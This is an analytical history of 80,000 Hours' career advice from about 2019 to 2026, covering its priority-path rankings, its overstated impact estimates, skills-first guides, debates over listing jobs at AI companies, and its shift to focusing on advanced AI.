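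This account overlaps with Ngo's, since a job that acquaintances immediately approve of has status. As a remedy, Wiblin proposed showing more respect for the courage of people who find their own way. But Wiblin also wrote that anyone who could get a job at DeepMind or Open Philanthropy, the large funder, should probably take it. If that is right, these jobs are among the best available, and people will keep admiring those who get them. The post could probably do no more than encourage readers to respect other choices too.

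Wiblin's best evidence of alternatives was the job board, which then listed 131 jobs in AI research and policy, 95 in international coordination, 66 in biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, 34 on nuclear issues and 48 others. AI made up about 35% of the total. Many of the employers had no connection to effective altruism.

In the comments, Adam Scholl suggested that applicants might also be crowding into a few organisations they already know because they expect most of the impact to come from them. Scholl asked whether Wiblin disagreed with that expectation or only wanted applicants to spread out more. If impact is concentrated, people should apply elsewhere mainly because they are unlikely to get in, but if it isn't, they may have been aiming at the wrong jobs from the start. Another commenter, gavintaylor, pointed out that the movement might have found only some of the best organisations,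 and that applicants who spread out could then discover or start the rest.

A third commenter, LuisMota, already knew that the top careers were very competitive and had planned for failure, but didn't know enough about the alternatives to choose one. In LuisMota's experience, it was much easier to find material on why to enter a path than on how to do it. LuisMota asked for help exploring unfamiliar fields and for stories of people who had found good jobs at organisations the movement had never heard of. Mayer had earlier defended the site as a place to learn this kind of planning, but LuisMota had been planning for several years and still found the guidance thin.

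The impression that 80,000 Hours approved of some careers and not others persisted after its lists grew longer. *Request for input* (2022), an EA Forum post, asked how 80,000 Hours had influenced the movement over the previous two years. In an October 2022 reply, a reader called lincolnq thought the advice still nudged people into "approved careers" and discouraged them from everything else, but expected that it was also helping some people make better choices. This is only one person's opinion, but it is predictable, because readers can still see which careers come first even when a second list is added to the priorities.

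### How many careers the advice changed

80,000 Hours' own evaluation found that it had claimed too much, which it called the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. Critics at the time were worried that it had too much influence.

The discovery began when Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), contacted some of the people behind the most valuable plan changes in the 2018 review. Cotra asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours reported that some of them described a significantly smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on the tracked plan changes by a factor of two.

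80,000 Hours then re-examined its records, and five changes that it had rated 100 or more failed its new standard. It concluded that it had been too ready to believe it had altered the long-term direction of someone's career. This was especially true of people who already had ties to effective altruism, because the movement often helps its members change careers without 80,000 Hours' involvement.

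80,000 Hours also found that, when its advice led someone to change careers sooner, it had not properly accounted for the skills they would otherwise have gained first. For example, an advising call might lead someone to enter AI policy two years early. Without the call, they might have spent those years in a government job and arrived better prepared, so the call is worth less than two full years of work. 80,000 Hours had also been confused about what people gave up by changing careers, which probably made its work look more cost-effective than it was.

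These findings weaken one of the reasons the organisation had given for its narrow focus, that a few large career changes were easier to bring about and track than many small ones. They weaken the overall case for that focus less, because even at half the value the organisation guessed in 2018, a top-rated change would still be worth more than 100 minor ones.

They also don't show that critics were wrong about its influence on the movement. Cotra asked individuals what 80,000 Hours had done for them. Someone who chose AI safety because all their friends admired it might truthfully give 80,000 Hours little credit, even if the friends had got the idea from its website. 80,000 Hours suspected that its new system was missing a substantial part of the organisation's impact.

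The new system had two parts. One applied fixed criteria to a wide range of plan changes, so that different staff would rate them more consistently. The other examined the most valuable cases in depth, and staff no longer simply accepted people's claims that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change direction. In its review of November 2020, 80,000 Hours reported 188 plan changes under the first part and a net 11 under the second, after adding 12 and removing one that no longer met the standard.

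In the same review, 80,000 Hours said it no longer believed that it had produced as many plan changes in 2018 or 2019 as in 2017, although its budget had grown. The public list of priority paths appeared in August 2018, and no obvious surge in plan changes followed. This is weak evidence about the list, because career changes take years to show up and the organisation had already been steering people towards the priority paths in 2017. Its leading explanation for the drop was that its audience had grown dramatically from 2015 to 2017, which gave it a one-off supply of people who were easy to help.

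Todd's estimate of plan changes per full-time staff member in 2018 and 2019 fell by 20%, while the estimate for the two years before rose. Todd still judged that, at that rate, the programmes were well worth expanding, and proposed adding the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff in 2021 and 7.5 in 2022.

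## 2021–2026: new rankings, a skills-first approach and a narrower focus on AI

The priority paths stayed at the top of 80,000 Hours' advice after the longer lists of 2020. Todd announced changes to the top ten in a Twitter thread. *Benjamin Todd*, an upcarta page that collects his writing, dates the thread to 25 March 2022. One of the additions was founding new organisations, on which 80,000 Hours had already published a profile in November 2021.

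### The top ten of March 2022

Todd described the process in four steps:

1. List the most pressing global problems.
2. Identify the key bottlenecks to progress on them.
3. Find career paths that would relieve those bottlenecks and that 30 or more people could pursue.
4. Rank the paths by impact, assuming the same personal fit for each.

The first three steps resemble the start of the method in the 2018 article. One anonymous contributor had objected that a small organisation will ignore a career open to only three people, and the minimum of 30 people made excluding such careers a rule. The last step is to judge which path would do the most good for someone equally suited to all of them. Few people are, and Todd warned that the ranking was sketchy and that a reader's own fit would usually matter more.

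Todd gave a reason for each main change. Founding organisations joined the list because funding for the top problems had grown, and people who could start projects were now the scarcest. For a similar reason, earning to give dropped to a second tier called "sometimes recommended". Operations management, which had become less of a bottleneck a few years earlier, returned because new organisations were growing fast. AI safety technical research moved above AI policy because demand for technical staff had risen. Todd narrowed the China path to AI safety and governance, arguing that China had little AI safety research and might well develop the most powerful systems within 50 years. The second tier held about 25 paths in four groups, including a new path on organising a local effective altruism group.

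These are all judgements about which skills were scarce, not responses to the complaints about status or narrowness. The second tier did, however, give readers more to choose from.

Funding became less plentiful after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. 80,000 Hours wrote that it deeply regretted having presented the exchange's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a positive example of earning to give. Earning to give had lost its place eight months before the collapse, so the scandal can't explain that change. It may help explain why founding organisations had moved to an unranked second group by September 2025. By then 80,000 Hours was recommending earning to give as a way to support "funding-constrained" organisations.

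### Skills before paths

Meanwhile, a different approach to career advice was becoming more popular. *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (Karnofsky, 2021) suggested that people start from "aptitudes", broad abilities that are useful in many jobs and causes. These included running organisations, rising through a bureaucracy, researching the big questions of longtermism, communicating ideas and founding new organisations. Holden Karnofsky had helped create GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

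The recommended jobs overlapped heavily with those of 80,000 Hours, but progress was judged by whether someone was developing an aptitude rather than whether they had entered a path. People can develop an aptitude almost anywhere, while entering a path depends partly on whether a suitable job is open. For example, someone who wants to explain ideas to the public can take nearly any job in journalism and find out within two or three years whether they are good at it by the standards of that trade. Karnofsky thought that performing well mattered more at this stage than working for an organisation with an inspiring mission. The approach would not make the coveted jobs easier to get, but it gave people something to do next, which LuisMota and others had found missing.

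Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they agreed with most of the post. They admitted that their five broad career categories were too general and that the priority paths often overshadowed them. In the notes to a podcast interview with Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours said it talked about paths partly because people seemed to prefer the most concrete advice. Mayer had said much the same in 2019 about the appeal of a list.

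80,000 Hours published its first guides to individual skills in September 2023 and launched the full series in February 2024. It wrote in *Our new series on building skills* (2024) that discussions with Karnofsky and the post on aptitudes had partly inspired the focus on skills. The eight skill sets were research, engineering, software, communication, building organisations, working in politics or policy, first-hand knowledge of a rising power, and expertise in one of the top problems. Readers were meant to build one of these first and apply it in a particular path later.

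The main reason was that many readers were now neglecting career capital to have an impact immediately. 80,000 Hours argued that this was usually a mistake for young people. A few jobs do far more good than the rest, and career capital is one of the main ways to reach them, so someone who skips it may give up a lot of impact later for a little now. The organisation applied this even to urgent problems, and thought the decision to do a PhD in machine learning should not depend much on how soon someone expects advanced AI.

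Skills-first advice helps with one older complaint, because a person who never enters a top path still has a skill employers want. It is less helpful to readers who dispute the choice of problems, since 80,000 Hours picked the eight skill sets for their usefulness on the problems it already considered most pressing.

### How 80,000 Hours decided the order

80,000 Hours continued to rank career paths. In an EA Forum discussion, apparently from 2023, a member called Vasco asked whether the ranking combined particular people's personal ratings and, if so, whose they were and how they were weighted. The answer mattered because of the organisation's reach. In the 2022 EA Survey, 58% of about 3,480 respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism.

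Arden Koehler, the website director, replied that there was no vote or formula. Koehler surveyed staff and outside advisers for their own rankings, the team discussed the paths continually, and Koehler then made the final judgement, starting from the previous list and adjusting it as new information came in. Koehler acknowledged that one person's views therefore had an outsized influence, but gave other people's opinions a lot of weight and wanted a list the whole organisation could endorse. Only two staff members were working on research at the time.

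80,000 Hours had dropped its numerical scores for global problems. According to Koehler, the calculations had not really shaped the team's views, and the numbers looked more precise than they were. Koehler also ranked paths lower if very few readers could follow them. One commenter asked about becoming US president, since many people could try and might do useful work along the way. Koehler agreed that it might be worth trying, but thought a prominent article should describe goals that at least a good handful of readers could reach.

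This is a defensible way for a small team to reach a judgement, but it makes the list slow to change. Todd, Wiblin and their colleague Howie Lempel had shaped the earlier versions, so a path's position could partly reflect what they had thought years before. The surveys were also unpublished, so readers could not tell whether the advisers broadly agreed or were sharply divided.

Vasco suggested using a formal method to combine people's rankings, to see whether the result differed much from Koehler's, or building a new scoring model from the factors that actually drove the team's views. Koehler was unsure that another model was worth the time and expected it to seem just as falsely precise. That objection is fair for a scoring model but weaker for combining the rankings. Koehler was already collecting people's personal rankings, so publishing an average beside the final list would have taken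 little extra work and shown how far the final judgement departed from it.

Another commenter pointed out that the six advisers named on the website all had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Koehler said there were many more, whom the site left out for practical reasons. The ideal adviser had both expertise and shared values, but it was usually hard to find credible experts willing to give their time. People who shared the organisation's values tended to be keener to help. They are also more likely to share its ranking of problems, so their agreement is weaker support for the list than outsiders' agreement would be.

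A university teacher in the same discussion was reluctant to send students to 80,000 Hours unless they were already longtermists, and wanted the movement's largest careers organisation to be non-partisan. The teacher also raised a criticism of longtermist calculations, that lowering a risk now achieves much less if the risk does not stay low afterwards. Koehler accepted that reducing existential risk was therefore probably not of "astronomical" value, but still considered it very valuable. On partisanship, Koehler gave the same answer as Todd had in 2020, that the organisation was trying to work out which problems were most pressing, all things considered, and tell readers what it concluded.

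Koehler conceded that 80,000 Hours did not announce changes systematically. It had sent a newsletter that April explaining why information security was now a priority path, and had made a similar announcement about expertise in AI hardware. Both had been on the secondary list in 2020. Information security was there because the organisation had not yet studied it closely.

### AI governance moves to first place

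In late August 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* ranked AI governance and policy first and AI safety technical research second, reversing the order Todd had announced in 2022. It gave nine reasons, several of which concerned the work available. Governments seemed more willing to act than a few years before, and the number of governance jobs was growing especially fast. Experts were increasingly enthusiastic about "technical AI governance", in which people with technical skills help to shape policy, for example by designing tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Many people with technical track records were already moving into governance.

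The other reasons were about what policy could achieve that technical work could not. Even a method that made AI systems safe would help only if companies used it consistently, which might take regulation. Policy could slow development and give researchers more time. It could also address dangers other than AI systems escaping human control, such as people using AI to build weapons or entrench a dictatorship. AI companies were by then pushing back against regulation, so sensible policies might need more advocates.

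These are good reasons to expect more from governance than in 2022, when the ranking reflected demand for technical staff. They are weaker reasons to rank it above technical research, because 80,000 Hours didn't estimate what one more person would achieve in either field. It also said that the boundary between the two was blurry and that technical research would "easily be many people's best option". Both paths had been in the top two since 2018, so the swap probably mattered most to people who could do either.

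### The complaint about jobs at AI companies

Another reason for the swap was that people in governance jobs at AI companies could influence how the technology develops. Critics thought the organisation was already too willing to send people to such companies. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless and had not prioritised meaningful safety work. 80,000 Hours itself noted that, until May 2024, OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Raemon accepted that some individuals might do good there, but only if they had unusual skill and a plan for coping with the environment, and a job board can't check for either.

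The head of the job board, who had also lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise safety, replied that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer and that the board now carried only OpenAI's information security and direct safety jobs. One commenter argued that a careful person in such a job was better than a careless one. Raemon answered that so many safety staff had left that careful people did not seem able to help much from inside. Another participant doubted that anyone qualified for a safety job at OpenAI needed a job board to hear of it. If so, the listings did little good and may mainly have made the company look respectable.

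80,000 Hours set out its position in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which it substantially updated in August 2024. Koehler (2024), presenting the new version on the EA Forum, wrote that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs. 80,000 Hours' recommendation was "it's complicated". It thought some roles in safety research, governance and security were probably among the highest-impact jobs anywhere, partly because staff inside a company have access to its models and computing power. But it thought the overwhelming majority of roles probably sped up the development of dangerous systems, and it advised people to generally avoid work whose main effect was to do so.

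The organisation rejected the common excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, because the person hired would probably be better at the work than the next candidate and so do more harm. It also warned that colleagues can change a person's views and that high pay can make it hard to leave.

Much of the disagreement is about whether safety research at a company reduces risk overall. 80,000 Hours gave the example of training models on human feedback, which made them easier to control but also more useful, and so arguably sped up the field. It guessed that much research of this kind still lowered risk on balance, but said this was very controversial.

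The complaint returned in July 2025, when 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel about AI. One academic followed the links from its first long video to the job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at leading AI companies, while the article on whether to work for them was much harder to find. The article does little for readers who go straight from the video to a job application. The academic also thought that years of such advice had drawn ethically motivated people away from universities, where they could have been independent critics. The job board's staff replied that they did not post these companies' jobs if the work would advance AI capabilities.

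By 2026, 80,000 Hours was also addressing people who already worked at frontier AI companies. Its *What should you do next?* told them that they had rare influence that might soon disappear. One of its examples was a former OpenAI governance lead who had become chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argued that the whole effective altruism movement had grown too close to AI companies.

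### The decision to focus on advanced AI

In July 2022, 80,000 Hours noted that its recent content had probably underemphasised AI. The next month, it published a new profile of the risks from power-seeking AI systems. In 2025, staff still felt that the website did not reflect how urgent they thought the problem was.

80,000 Hours announced in April 2025 that it would put its proactive effort into helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. It thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Few people were working on the risks, and laws and norms were still taking shape, so there was limited time to influence them.

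80,000 Hours would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. Existing articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently, and other jobs would have to meet a higher standard to appear on the job board. Staff would judge work by how much it helped AI go well, rather than how closely it was about AI, so work on pandemics made more likely by AI still counted. A print edition of the general career guide would still go ahead. The organisation also repeated that not everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

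A commenter called Rocky found the new direction valuable but was "deeply saddened" by the loss of the old organisation. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to keep at least a small version of its broad service and to launch the AI work under another name, arguing that new projects could not quickly replace thirteen years of work, public trust and a high position in search results. Rocky also argued that if AI really was about to transform the world, the world would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics more than ever, including those who doubted the forecasts.

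Staff replied that they might still launch a separate website, but first had to decide how to use their existing staff and site. They saw less of a break than Rocky did, because AI had been their top-ranked problem since 2016. The ranking had indeed stayed the same, but the work had changed more than their reply suggested. In 2020 Todd had planned to spend about half of the organisation's effort outside the priority paths. Now the organisation suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity and nuclear security, and named Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as alternatives for other readers.

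The announcement was also in tension with the advice on skills. 80,000 Hours now encouraged people to consider plans that would produce results sooner, and someone who started a five-year PhD in 2025 would finish around the date by which it thought AGI plausible. But in September 2025 its careers page still told people to focus on building skills early on.

80,000 Hours kept the new focus in the strategy it published in May 2026. It called dangers from advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin", naming systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological threats that AI makes worse. It estimated that only a few thousand people worked on these issues. It described itself as "cause-neutral", meaning it would change its focus if it stopped believing that AI came first. This differs from the impartiality between causes that weeatquince had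 wanted, which would have let each reader's priorities guide the advice.

The strategy gave a later date than the 2025 announcement, saying that AI would probably be able to do the most economically valuable intellectual work by 2040 and might do so much sooner. 80,000 Hours said it chose a conservative date so that the document would not quickly become outdated. It also widened its main audience to people aged roughly 18 to 45 and the AI models they consult. By November 2026 it was offering anyone a free AI career adviser, though people still had to apply for calls with staff.

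### The lists compared

The table shows what happened to the ten paths of 2018. Numbers show a path's position on the list. The November 2026 menu doesn't number the paths, but groups them into "AI-focused career paths" and "Other top paths".

| Path in 2018 | 2018 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy and strategy | 1 | 1 | AI-focused |
| AI safety technical research | 2 | 2 | AI-focused |
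| Grantmaking | 3 | 7 | AI-focused, as grantmaking for AI safety |
| Work in effective altruist organisations | 4 | 8, as building the movement | Other |
| Operations management | 5 | 10 | Other |
| Global priorities research | 6 | 11 | Not in the menu |
| Biorisk | 7 | 3 | Other |
| China specialists | 8 | 6, for AI only | AI-focused |
| Earning to give | 9, in quantitative trading | Unranked | Other |
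| Decision-making psychology | 10 | Unranked, as forecasting and decisions | Not in the menu |

In September 2025 80,000 Hours ranked eleven paths. Only information security, AI hardware and nuclear weapons had no counterpart in the 2018 list. 80,000 Hours again assumed equal personal fit for each path, and added that the best jobs in a lower-ranked path would often be better than most jobs in a higher-ranked one.

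In April 2026 the 80,000 Hours menu listed six AI-focused paths and nine others, and by November it listed nine and eight. Global priorities research was no longer among the others, and the AI group had gained "macrostrategy research", the study of how AI will transform the world and what to prioritise as a result. In 2018 only two of the ten paths were specifically about AI, though this comparison exaggerates the shift a little because the later menu divides AI work more finely. The November menu still included global health and factory farming among its "core problems", even though the organisation had largely stopped researching careers in them.

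The name "priority paths" gradually fell out of use. Koehler still used it in about 2023, but by April 2024 the 80,000 Hours website menu listed them as "top high-impact career paths". In August 2025 the old "priority-paths" web address led to an archive headed "Top-recommended careers".

By June 2026, 80,000 Hours had stopped ranking career paths. Its *Top career paths* listed more than 20 guides, most in alphabetical order, and told readers to start with a broad list and choose by personal fit. The first six were labelled "key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding (getting more people to work on AI safety), grantmaking, biosecurity, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance. AI safety technical research, which had never ranked below second on the earlier lists, did not get the label.
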